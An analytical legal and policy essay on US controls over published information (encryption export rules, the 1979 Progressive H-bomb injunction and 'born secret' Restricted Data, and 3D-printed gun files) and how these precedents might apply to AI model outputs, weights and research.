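| January 2000 | Export most retail products with keys of any length after one review, and post public source code after notifying the government |

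The move to Commerce could have freed published encryption code at once, because the EAR exempt published information. Clinton's order prevented this by directing Commerce to control encryption software based on what it could do, regardless of any information it contained. A much weaker form of that restriction is still in force. Paragraph (b) of *§ 734.7 Published* in the Code of Federal Regulations keeps published encryption software under the EAR unless the source code meets conditions in § 742.15(b).

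A programmer now usually meets those conditions just by posting her source code publicly. If the code uses non-standard cryptography, roughly a method that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has published, she must also email the web address or a copy to the Commerce Department and the NSA. Before 2021 she had to do this for standard methods too. The compiled program, which is the form a computer runs, is exempt only if its source code also qualifies. A company that gives away an encryption app but keeps the source code private must therefore rely on other parts of the export rules.

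The programmer needs no permission and does not have to wait for an answer. Through the rule, the NSA learns where to find unfamiliar code, but the rule does not stop anyone else from downloading it.

### Why the controls failed

Several groups were making the same discoveries. At GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, James Ellis had the idea of public-key cryptography in 1970. Clifford Cocks found a method equivalent to RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found one like Diffie and Hellman's in 1974. GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997, but the Americans needed only two to six years to reach the same results without its help. Merkle had also begun working on the problem independently, as a student at Berkeley. Inman told the House committee that none of the ideas published so far were new to the government, which had usually examined them some years before. The NSA was therefore ahead, but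 outsiders were catching up without any access to its files. A secrecy order on one of these inventors would have gained only the time until the next one published. (AI models can also sometimes rediscover knowledge that their developers withheld from the training data.)

American rules could not stop foreign supply either. Researchers in Switzerland published IDEA, a strong cipher with a 128-bit key, in the early 1990s, and PGP used it. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Foreign customers could buy strong encryption from other countries, so American sellers bore part of the cost of the controls.

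Commercial demand turned a dispute about a military technology into one about banking and, later, online shopping. The government had encouraged this itself, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES. Hellman had argued in 1977 that weak commercial cryptography would threaten national security, and Inman came round to much the same view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now want to know how quickly researchers could make good systems available to protect companies' information as well as the government's. He gave the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm that poor security outside the government could do.

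The rules also controlled something only weakly linked to the harm the NSA feared. In a 1980 report to Congress, the Commerce Department judged that publishing technical data usually had little effect on national security, because readers rarely manage to use such data without help from the people who produced it. That argument fits cryptography poorly, since a reader can do so much with a short description. But the NSA lost intelligence when a government or company it was watching adopted a strong system throughout its communications and used it correctly, not when a foreign engineer understood RSA. A government or company that obtained Karn's disk would still have had much to do before reaching that point. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people with good cryptographic tools often still choose bad keys or make other mistakes that leave their messages readable.

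### What delay may have been worth

A control that fails to keep a secret can still be useful if it delays the loss. Supporters of the export rules could argue that the rules never needed to stop experts. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for years the international versions of popular American programs came with 40-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke one such key from the Netscape web browser in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations. The NSA could presumably have done it much faster. The agency could read foreign users' traffic for as long as they kept the weak versions, even though better products were on sale.

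The public evidence for this benefit is thin. Inman told the House committee in 1980 that another committee, which oversees intelligence in secret, had seen documented cases in which the country had lost vital information because of publication in the United States. He could not describe the cases, so outsiders could not check how serious they were or whether a restriction would have prevented them. Decades later he told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners had adopted the new cryptography more slowly than he expected and that the damage had been smaller than he feared. This fits the argument for delay, but he attributed the slow adoption to a lack of demand, not to the controls. Most members of a National Research Council committee had received classified briefings, and the committee's main report, in 1996, recommended relaxing the export controls gradually but not abolishing them.

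The best-documented delay came from an agreement not to publish. While designing DES in the 1970s, IBM's researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers by studying how small changes in a message affect the encrypted result. They strengthened DES against it and, at the NSA's request, did not publish the method. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. For about fifteen years, designers who did not know the attack could not defend against it. The secret lasted because very few people knew it and they all agreed to keep it. Public-key cryptography could no longer be kept secret this way after 1976.

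The weak keys of the 1990s also outlasted the policy that produced them. In 2015, fifteen years after the main relaxation of export controls, security researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade encryption. An attacker on the network could make some modern browsers use it and then decrypt the traffic.

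## The 1979 H-bomb article and nuclear information classified from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act, which Bobby Inman of the NSA had wanted to imitate for cryptography, reaches further than secrecy orders or export rules. It makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Only one court has ruled directly on whether the government can use this power to stop a publication. It did so in 1979, when the political magazine *The Progressive* wanted to explain how a hydrogen bomb works.

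### Restricted Data

Physicists kept nuclear secrets before any law required it. Mark and Scher, who study nuclear secrecy as a precedent for AI, recount that in 1940 Leo Szilard and others began withholding papers from journals. One of the papers reported that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which makes graphite a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor's chain reaction can continue. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, an error the American paper might have corrected. They gave up on graphite and never obtained enough of the alternative, heavy water.

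Congress made nuclear secrecy a legal duty in 1946 and rewrote the law in 1954. The law covers Restricted Data, which means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or on the use of that material to produce energy. Data leaves this category only when the government declassifies it or formally moves it to another category.

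Ordinary classification starts with an official's decision. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, an authorised official must find that disclosure could damage national security, and the information must belong to the government or be under its control, so officials cannot use the order to classify a private chemist's notebook. Classification under the order normally has an end date at most 25 years away, while Restricted Data has no end date. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* requires officials to keep reviewing Restricted Data and to release whatever they can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

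In practice, secrecy is less automatic for private work. The Energy Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), allow only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing, and the department must then publicly announce the decision, though it need not reveal any details. Before classifying any new information, officials must consider how widely known it is and whether publication would help public discussion. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they cannot classify it. They presume that basic science, including mathematics and physics, is unclassified and that detailed weapon designs are classified.

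The same rules presume that new information fitting the definition is Restricted Data until an official decides. They do not explain how this presumption fits with the requirement of a written decision by the Secretary. A private physicist who works out something about weapons therefore cannot be sure whether her notes are already secret or will become secret only if the Secretary makes that decision.

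Under the Act, disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation can bring life imprisonment. Disclosing it "with reason to believe" that someone will use it for either purpose can bring up to ten years in prison. The government can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to commit either offence.

The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a deregulation measure issued in May, would have made the department's rules on Restricted Data expire after five years unless the department renewed them. The department withdrew the measure in July after objections, but a parallel proposal is still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the rules expired, the department's procedures would end but the Restricted Data category would remain, because it comes from the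 Atomic Energy Act.

### The article and the injunction

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote an account of the hydrogen bomb using unclassified publications and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. On 27 February 1979, *The Progressive* sent his article to the department and asked it to check the technical accuracy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), officials decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. They telephoned the editors, met them the next day and offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The magazine replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued on 8 March.

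The magazine argued that Morland had used only what any diligent person could find, and that other nations already had the information or could get it. The government answered that part of the article's content had never been published, and that the rest was dangerous because it brought together concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, swore that the public literature did not contain the article's design.

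Judge Robert Warren agreed with the government. The article contained concepts that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to how Morland had assembled the information, which took enough expertise to recognise what was relevant and to ask the right questions or guess well. Warren compared this to the work of G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, a calculation that very few of the magazine's readers could have done.

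Warren thought the article could help a "medium size nation" avoid failed approaches and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, because the job takes a large industry and many skilled people. When the magazine said the information was easy to obtain, he replied that only five countries had the weapon, some 26 years after the first American test. The small number of countries is weak evidence that the information was hard to obtain, since by his own account most countries also lacked the industry.

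He then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but people can repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error. Wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Because of this "disparity of risk", he granted the injunction on 26 March. To his knowledge, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

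The comparison leaves out probability. If the worst outcome is annihilation and the judge does not ask how much more likely the article makes it, the government will win every case about nuclear weapons. Warren held that the harm would be direct, immediate and irreparable, which was Justice Stewart's phrase from the Pentagon Papers case. But Stewart had required that damage would "surely" result, and Warren found that the article "could" speed up some unnamed country's programme. His best answer to this objection was that delay itself has value. He pointed out that Hitler got his V-1 and V-2 weapons working too late to change the outcome of the war.

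Warren also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He was surely right about most debates, but Morland and his editor wanted to show that the secrecy system did not work, and printing a secret is the most convincing way to show that it is easy to discover.

The Federation of American Scientists, which filed a brief in the case, urged both sides to settle out of court. It warned that the same conflict could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered to appoint five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists, but the mediation never took place.

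### The motion to reconsider

The magazine returned to court in June with new evidence. The government had mistakenly declassified two reports on hydrogen weapons in full, and they had been on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Both sides now agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. The magazine also submitted newspaper and magazine articles, some written because of the case.

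In his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused to lift the injunction. He held that the mistaken declassification had not put the reports in the public domain. Library staff had removed them as soon as the government noticed the error, and he could not tell whether any foreign scientist or spy had read them. He accepted the government's description of the press articles as speculation. They vaguely mentioned some of the right ideas among others, whereas Morland's account was accurate, detailed and complete.

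The distinction between a guess and an authoritative account makes sense, because a weapons designer who reads ten conflicting theories still has to find out which one is true. Warren's treatment of the library reports is harder to defend. Nobody knew who had read them, and he counted this uncertainty against the magazine, although the government is supposed to bear the burden of justifying a prior restraint. His conclusion also differs sharply from the Second Circuit's later reading of the arms-export rules in *Stagg*, under which information in a public library is in the public domain whether or not the government approved its release.

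The injunction encouraged people to look for the secret. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* describes how physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources from which a reader could find it. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. In September the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published his letter, and other papers threatened to do the same.

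The government dropped the case, and the appeals court lifted the injunction without deciding whether it had been lawful. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. The encyclopedia suggests that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent, but the opinion does not bind other courts.

The lawsuit delayed the article by about six months. During the case, the government also revealed publicly that Morland had the design right. The magazine had asked it to confirm this in February, and a foreign reader could not otherwise have known it. The next countries to claim a hydrogen bomb test were India in 1998 and North Korea in 2016, and no public evidence connects either programme to the article. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that publication was harmless, since a government that had used the article would be unlikely to admit it.

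### What trained people could work out

Warren's reasoning depended on assembly being difficult. The government already had evidence on this from the Nth Country Experiment, the test at Livermore in which three young physicists designed an atomic bomb from unclassified information. "Nth country" meant whichever nation might be next to build one. The experiment ran from 1964 to 1967 and took about three person-years of work.

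The physicists could not read classified research, but everything they wrote, even notes on scrap paper, was classified as soon as they wrote it. The public can still read only a heavily censored summary of their work, which shows that Livermore's experts judged the design credible but leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check that judgement.

The experiment suggests that keeping weapons research secret would not by itself have stopped a country with a few good physicists from producing a first design. It is weaker evidence about the hydrogen bomb, because the three participants designed the simpler fission type. They also had computing support, and laboratory specialists told them how their proposed tests would turn out, whereas a small country would have had to run the tests itself.

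In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear bomb on paper from public information to show that the government should guard plutonium better. Zhang and Henderson report in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. The design shows how far a student could get with public sources, but nobody built it, so it doesn't show that the weapon would have worked.

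### When nuclear information is already public

Both ordinary classification and Restricted Data can apply to information that people can already find. They differ most in what happens after an official release.

| Situation | Ordinary classified information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Someone leaks it | It stays classified | It stays classified, but a credible leak prompts officials to consider declassifying it |
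| Someone combines unclassified facts | Officials can classify the combination if it reveals something the separate facts do not | Officials can classify the combination, even if the added value lies only in selection, arrangement or completeness |
| An agency properly declassifies and releases it, then wants it back | The head of the agency must approve in writing, and officials must be able to recover it without drawing undue attention | The limits in the executive order do not apply |
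| Time passes | It usually becomes public on a set date | Nothing changes without a decision |

Section 1.7 of Executive Order 13526 limits when an agency can reclassify information it has released. The head of the agency must decide document by document that reclassification will prevent significant and demonstrable damage. Officials must also be able to recover the information, which is possible for a report on one library shelf but not for a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

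The Act has a narrower procedure for Restricted Data. Since 2013, officials have been able to return some information to this category after moving it to another class of secrets, where it stayed classified. Information that the department has properly declassified no longer meets the definition of Restricted Data. The department can still classify new findings in a subject it has declassified, unless they are already widespread in the open literature.

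The government treats mistaken releases, like the two reports at Los Alamos, as errors to repair. A law in the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions* requires the Energy Secretary to report to Congress every quarter on any Restricted Data released by mistake in declassified records.

Under the rules on combinations, unclassified information can become classified in two ways. In classification by association, two unclassified facts become classified when someone joins them in a particular way. For instance, if one public document describes a test and another names the weapon, a sentence that connects them may be classified. In classification by compilation, a large number of similar unclassified items become classified because bringing them together adds enough value to justify it. Officials never mark individual paragraphs of such a compilation as classified, because no paragraph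 is classified on its own.

People with access to nuclear secrets must also follow a "no comment" policy, which forbids them to "confirm or expand upon the classification status or technical accuracy" of possible Restricted Data in a newspaper or on a website. Confirmation can do more damage than the original publication, because readers learn which of many rumours to believe. A weapons scientist who copies a passage from a public book into her report must have the report reviewed, since the book may contain information that is still classified.

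The policy preserves the uncertainty that made the 1979 press articles less useful than Morland's. It also burdens people who want to behave responsibly, because an author who asks whether a paragraph is dangerous may get no answer. If the government then goes to court to block the paragraph, it tells everyone that it considers the paragraph dangerous.

### Whether a model's answers or weights could be Restricted Data

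Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may already apply to AI. If a model explains how to build a nuclear weapon, they think its answer may well count as communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources. They rely on the government's argument in the *Progressive* case that the danger lay in combining information in a new way. They also suggest that an open-weight model could itself be born secret as soon as training encodes the information in its weights, because anyone could retrieve it from them. If a closed model has effective filters, only its answers might be born secret.

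The rules on compilation support the first part of this. A model that selects the right facts from hundreds of papers and puts them in order does the kind of work that impressed Warren. But under the Energy Department's own procedure, if the model's answer counts as privately generated information, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must classify it in writing before the Act applies. The government could reply that an answer matching a design it has already classified needs no new decision, and the rules do not settle whether that is correct. Much of what a model can explain about nuclear physics is also in textbooks, and officials would have trouble justifying secrecy for that.

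Errors make the question harder because a model may answer correctly once and give a plausible but wrong answer the next time, and a user without expertise can't tell which is which. Warren treated vague and speculative articles as leaving the secret intact. On that reasoning, an unreliable answer discloses less than an accurate one, so a model poses a greater legal problem as it becomes more reliable. The government could not publicly say which answers were correct without confirming the information in them.

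Whether information is Restricted Data depends on its content, not on who has access to it. A weapon design is legally secret whether it is locked in a safe or pinned to a noticeboard. If model weights can contain Restricted Data, a company's closed weights may contain it too, and its staff may be handling nuclear secrets without clearances. An open release differs in that the company gives the information to everyone.

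Zhang and Henderson also raise the possibility that only the weights attributable to the nuclear information would be secret. Such a rule would be nearly unworkable, because a model spreads each fact across many weights that also serve other purposes. Warren's order covered only the technical passages, and *The Progressive* was free to print the rest of the article. A court has no similar way to separate the secret part of a model's weights from the rest. The nearest equivalent is unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model.

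#### What the developer would have to know

The Act punishes people who intend harm or have reason to believe that harm will follow. Model developers rarely intend to help anyone build a bomb, so a case against one would depend on whether it had reason to believe that harm would follow. Zhang and Henderson think this would be easy to prove. They read Warren as inferring the magazine's state of mind from the article's potential harm. They add that AI companies have publicly warned about nuclear risks, and quote Anthropic's October 2024 statement that models were substantially closer to posing real risks in this area.

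The facts of 1979 weaken that comparison. By the time Warren ruled, senior officials had told the editors that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help foreign nations. The editors also knew exactly what they were printing. A company that releases a model knows only that it might give a dangerous answer to some future question. The company's position would be closer to the editors' if the government tested the model and reported a particular problem, or if the company's own experts found one and it released the model anyway.

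This gives companies a reason to work with the government before release, since they cannot otherwise learn what is prohibited. Anthropic did so in 2025, when it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to develop a filter for nuclear conversations. Zhang and Henderson worry that such private arrangements suit a few large laboratories and leave smaller developers without guidance. They want the government to publish thresholds and a clear testing process, covering both open-weight models and AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research.

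#### Free speech and state law

The First Amendment probably protects a model's answers more than its weights. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a language model, treating the model as a tool for human speech, and they note that the Supreme Court also recognises a right to receive information. A government order banning certain answers in advance would then be a prior restraint, and the government would need strong evidence of harm to justify it. If they are also right that the weights are unprotected, the government could stop a model's release more easily than it could ban its outputs, although stopping the release would also withhold an enormous amount of harmless knowledge. No court has tested either point under the Atomic Energy Act.

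The Act may also limit what American states can do. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of large AI models liable for some catastrophic harms, including mass casualties from nuclear weapons. The governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that parts of such a law might be invalid because Congress already regulates nuclear information and the Act has no clause preserving state rules. Their argument does not apply to the biological and chemical parts of such a law, which the Act does not cover.

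After making the case for the Act, Zhang and Henderson question whether restricting information is the right approach. Morland and Phillips did their work without AI. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people get models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may do better to focus on later steps towards a weapon. For nuclear weapons, the obvious later step is obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium, which no model can supply.

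### The Act as a model for classifying AI research

Mark and Scher ask whether Congress could use the Act as a model for a law covering research that makes AI systems more capable, so that certain methods would be classified wherever someone discovered them. They see research secrecy as a complement to government approval of new models, because a dangerous method could spread even if no dangerous model did.

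Mark and Scher say that no agency has this power today. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and since 2024 judges have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to support his 2023 order on AI, lets the government secure supplies for national defence, but Mark and Scher doubt that it would let the government keep research secret.

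A new law would still have to survive the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic AI research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. A ban on publishing such research would be a classic prior restraint. They point out that in 1979 the government had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb does. Writing in September 2025, they saw no comparable demonstration for AI and doubted that a court would accept a speculative danger, even an existential one. Such a law would therefore need to identify the harm from a specific method, not just from AI in general.

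An AI law's reach would depend heavily on its wording about intent. Mark and Scher quote the Act's offence of disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help another country. An AI law limited to that offence would not cover a researcher who published a method for ordinary scientific reasons. To stop her, Congress would have to copy the "reason to believe" offence that the government used against *The Progressive*. The law would then reach people with no hostile purpose, which makes the free-speech objection stronger.

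The precedent is also weaker than the Act's long life suggests. The main judicial support for born secrecy is one trial judge's preliminary injunction, which lasted six months. Prosecutions are rare, partly because a trial can expose more secrets than the original leak. Mark and Scher cite the case of Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing documents that included Restricted Data to Israel. Prosecutors charged him with espionage instead of using the Atomic Energy Act. The Act may still deter people, but because the government seldom enforces it in court, its survival does not show that judges would uphold it.

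Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have contributed, at least indirectly, to the small number of nuclear states, nine by their count, and to the absence of any widely publicised case of a terrorist group with a nuclear weapon. The scarcity of bomb material is at least as good an explanation, and the Nth Country Experiment supports it. They acknowledge that AI lacks an equally strong physical barrier, because computers are much easier to obtain than plutonium. The lack of such a barrier would make secrecy more important for AI, since little else would stop a person who had learned the method, but it would also make secrecy harder to maintain.

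The Atomic Energy Act's approach also fits AI's subject matter poorly. Restricted Data covers a fairly narrow field in which the government has been the main customer and employer. AI methods are largely mathematics and software that companies use in ordinary products, and the Energy Department's rules presume that mathematics is unclassified. An AI version of the Act would have to reverse that presumption for whatever it covered, and officials would have to explain to thousands of researchers what was restricted without revealing the restricted information.

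A similar restriction on AI research would also have to work faster. The government had time to sue in 1979 because *The Progressive* sent officials the article in advance and then waited for its May issue. An AI researcher can post a paper and its code within minutes, and officials would usually learn of them when everyone else did.

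## Printable gun files and the control of ready-to-use instructions

When the US government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, it let programmers post most source code freely, but it has been stricter with guns. Since 2021, its export rules have controlled some computer files for making firearms even after someone publishes them. The files are for 3D printers, which build objects from thin layers of plastic or other material, and for computer-controlled cutting machines. Someone with the file, the machine and the materials can make a part without knowing how to design one.

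### From a plastic pistol to the Commerce Department

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company that promotes gun ownership, posted files for printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the company that the files might be technical data under the ITAR and that it should remove them while the department decided. The company complied, but by then other sites had copies, including The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing service outside the United States.

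The company counted about 100,000 downloads in the first two days. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by its lawyers Blackman and Flores (2026), refers to "millions of downloads" from its periods of open publication in 2012–13 and 2018. Both figures come from the company's side, and many people who downloaded the files may never have printed anything.

The State Department took two years to rule that some of the files were technical data, and the company had sued by then. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported the company in court, objected to making people seek a licence to publish through a process that had no binding standards, meaningful deadlines or judicial oversight. The two-year wait supports the complaint about deadlines.

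In 2016 a Fifth Circuit panel refused, by two votes to one, to let the company post its files while the case continued. The majority compared the harm from each possible mistake, much as Judge Warren had in the *Progressive* case. Waiting would delay the company if it later won, but files posted in the meantime would stay available on foreign sites indefinitely, even if it lost. This reasoning suits new designs better than the Liberator, which foreign sites already had. The majority did not decide whether the restriction violated the First Amendment. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she considered the restriction a prior restraint. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, urged the Supreme Court to reverse the decision, but the Court declined to take the case in January 2018.

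Six months later the government settled. The State Department agreed to let the company publish, to pay nearly $40,000 of its legal costs, and to pursue a plan to move most non-automatic guns from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's rules. The files went back online in late July 2018 for only a few days. A group of states sued in Seattle, and on 31 July a federal judge temporarily blocked the permission to publish. Everytown for Gun Safety (2018), which campaigns for stricter gun laws, asked the judge to keep the block in place. In November 2019 the judge cancelled the permission because the State Department had called such files dangerous for years and had not properly explained why it had changed its position.

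The EAR exempt most published information, so after the guns moved to Commerce, a single upload could have released a file from control. Commerce therefore added an exception in its January 2020 final rule to keep gun files controlled. The states sued again, and a judge kept the files under the State Department's control. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the transfer, which took effect for the files that May.

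### What the exception covers

The exception is paragraph (c) of § 734.7, the section of the Code of Federal Regulations that defines published information for the EAR. A published file remains under control if it meets four conditions:

- It is software or technology for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, that falls under one of four entries on the Commerce list. (The frame or receiver is the body that holds the firing mechanism, and American law treats it as the gun.)
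- Someone has made it available by posting it on the internet.
- It is in an electronic format, "such as AMF or G-code".
- It is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or other equipment that uses it to produce the frame, the receiver or the complete gun.

The two named formats show that a file can count as "ready" even if software still has to convert it. G-code lists the movements that a machine makes, but AMF only describes an object's shape, which another program must turn into movements for a particular printer. It is less clear whether the exception covers an editable design, which an engineer must first export to a printable format, though this may take a few clicks.

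The exception does not restrict explanations. A bookshop can sell a book that describes how the Liberator works, and a website can post a written account of its design or an ordinary drawing with dimensions. A publisher could print the G-code, as PGP's publisher did with its encryption program, because printed pages are not an electronic file on the internet. The dividing line is between explanations, which a reader has to understand and then act on, and executable files, which a machine can carry out for someone who understands very little of them.

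Paragraph (c) does not exempt files posted before the rule existed or files that many people already have. The Liberator files were therefore still controlled in 2021, eight years after the first upload. Published information is usually treated differently. An American who reposts an old gun file on an open website can't use the existing copies on The Pirate Bay as a defense.

The exception keeps the files under the export rules but doesn't ban them. A company needs a licence to send them to nearly any foreign country or to post them on a public website, where foreign readers can get them, but it can give the same files to an American in Texas without one. Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020 by screening visitors and excluding people outside the United States.

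### New Jersey's law

New Jersey tried to keep the files from its residents. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed, and from August to November the company sold the files by post on USB drives and memory cards instead of offering downloads. That November the state made it a crime to distribute such files to unlicensed people in New Jersey.

| | Paragraph (c) of the federal rule | New Jersey's law |
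|---|---|---|
| Who may not receive the file | Foreign recipients, unless the sender has a licence or an exception applies | Anyone in the state who is not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer |
| What the file makes | Firearms, frames and receivers | Also magazines and other components |
| How it is shared | Posting on the internet | Any means |
| What makes it controlled | It is ready for insertion into a machine | It may be used to program a 3D printer |

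Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files, challenged the state's actions. In *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (2020), Josh Blackman, a law professor and one of the company's lawyers, stressed that the company had contested only the limits on sharing files, not those on using them.

### When computer code counts as speech

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the company's complaint. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but only if the person claiming protection shows that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" is not covered, so a court does not ask whether the government had a good enough reason to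 restrict it.

Krause listed what a court should consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code, which people can read, or object code, which a computer runs
- how the writer or user interacts with it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

The opinion does not explain how much weight each of these should have.

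Krause rejected the reasoning in *Junger*, where the Sixth Circuit had compared source code to sheet music. She wrote that a musical score has no purely functional use, while some code does nothing but operate a machine. She also reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect something merely because it could teach an idea. Robbing a bank can show someone how to rob one, but the First Amendment does not cover the robbery. She found a closer comparison in aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products, like a compass, because pilots rely on them as tools. The comparison fits a finished print file well, but it fits an editable design less well because another engineer may study the design and improve it.

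The complaint failed for two reasons. First, the company had not identified which of its files the New Jersey law restricted. Its list included a text file about federal gun laws, which could not program a printer, and "files concerning" the Liberator, which might only describe the pistol's history. Second, the company had asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value without explaining what any particular file expressed. The trial judge had offered it a chance to add these details, but it appealed instead.

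The court therefore did not decide whether the First Amendment covers printable gun files. It recognised that design and manufacturing files may not fit neatly into either source code or object code. It also left open whether New Jersey's law is a prior restraint, whether it restricts too much speech, and how strong a justification the state would need if the files were speech. It rejected the argument that the phrase "may be used" made the law too vague, because the law covers only digital designs and instructions that can program a printer to make a gun or its parts.

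Readers have drawn very different conclusions from the Third Circuit's ruling. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* overstates the result, because the court rejected the vagueness challenge but never decided whether the law violates the First Amendment. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, if judges consider it expressive enough. That is closer to the opinion, although the ruling also makes companies prove that their code is expressive, which *Junger* would have let them assume.

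### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 April 2026, and the company asked the Supreme Court to review it in August. Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early. They want courts to accept first that code which communicates information is speech, and then to consider its function when deciding whether the government may restrict it. They point out that courts already treat threats and incitement as speech, and then ask when the government may punish them.

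They also argue that gun files "do not self-execute", because making a gun takes more software, equipment, materials and human judgement. In 2018, Everytown for Gun Safety had said that the same kind of code makes a printer produce a gun automatically. Both descriptions are partly right. A file does nothing until someone loads it, but that person doesn't have to design the gun.

The order of the two questions matters because, under the Third Circuit's approach, a publisher can lose before the government has to present any evidence of danger. According to the petition, a federal court in Florida adopted the approach within two weeks, in a case about a different publisher of gun files. But if courts treated all code as speech, the government would have to defend even a ban on distributing ransomware under the First Amendment, though the ban would probably survive.

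New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184. The Court requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December the Court had not decided whether to take the case. The request suggests that at least one justice wanted to know more, but the Court often refuses cases after requesting a response. It could also take this case without deciding anything about code, because the petition's first question is whether the federal court in New Jersey should have returned the case to Texas after the Fifth Circuit held that the transfer was unlawful.

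### What the controls can achieve

Gun files are still available despite the controls. Defense Distributed still distributes its own to people who pass its screening. *Third Circuit Code Is Speech Just Not for Guns* (2026), an article on the pro-gun site Bearing Arms, reports that California was pursuing people thousands of miles away for hosting such files, and that several other states were considering laws like New Jersey's. States would have little reason to take these steps if the files had become hard to find.

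New designs also come from abroad. In 2020 a designer in Germany released the FGC-9, a largely 3D-printed gun meant for people in countries with strict gun laws, and rebels in Myanmar later made and used it. American export rules generally do not cover a file that a foreigner creates and shares outside the United States. The federal rule therefore limits what American suppliers can share with foreign users, but those users can turn to other suppliers, and Americans can still get the files at home.

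A better argument for control is that most people do not search very hard. Someone may print a gun on impulse if the first search result is a tested design with clear instructions, but some people will give up if the only copies are on unfamiliar sites and may be incomplete or altered. The controls can also delay the release of new designs and stop large American websites from hosting the files. New Jersey's law probably makes the files hardest to get, because it also covers drives sent by post, though a resident can still ask a friend in another state for a copy.

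The evidence on casual users is too weak to show how large this effect is. The 100,000 early downloads show that many people were curious when a file was free and in the news, but not how many would have looked elsewhere if it had been unavailable, or how many made a working gun. A useful test would compare how many printed guns police recovered before and after a restriction, in places with and without it, though the results would be hard to interpret because printers became cheaper and designs improved over the same period. Extra effort probably deters some casual users and few determined ones, but nobody can reliably estimate how many in either group.

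### Whether model weights resemble a gun file or a book

Paragraph (c) does not cover AI models, because model weights are not software for producing a firearm. If a developer posts weights for anyone to download and share, the general rule appears to treat them as published. A government that wanted to control published weights could still argue that they should be treated like machine-ready files, which a machine can execute, and not like books, which explain.

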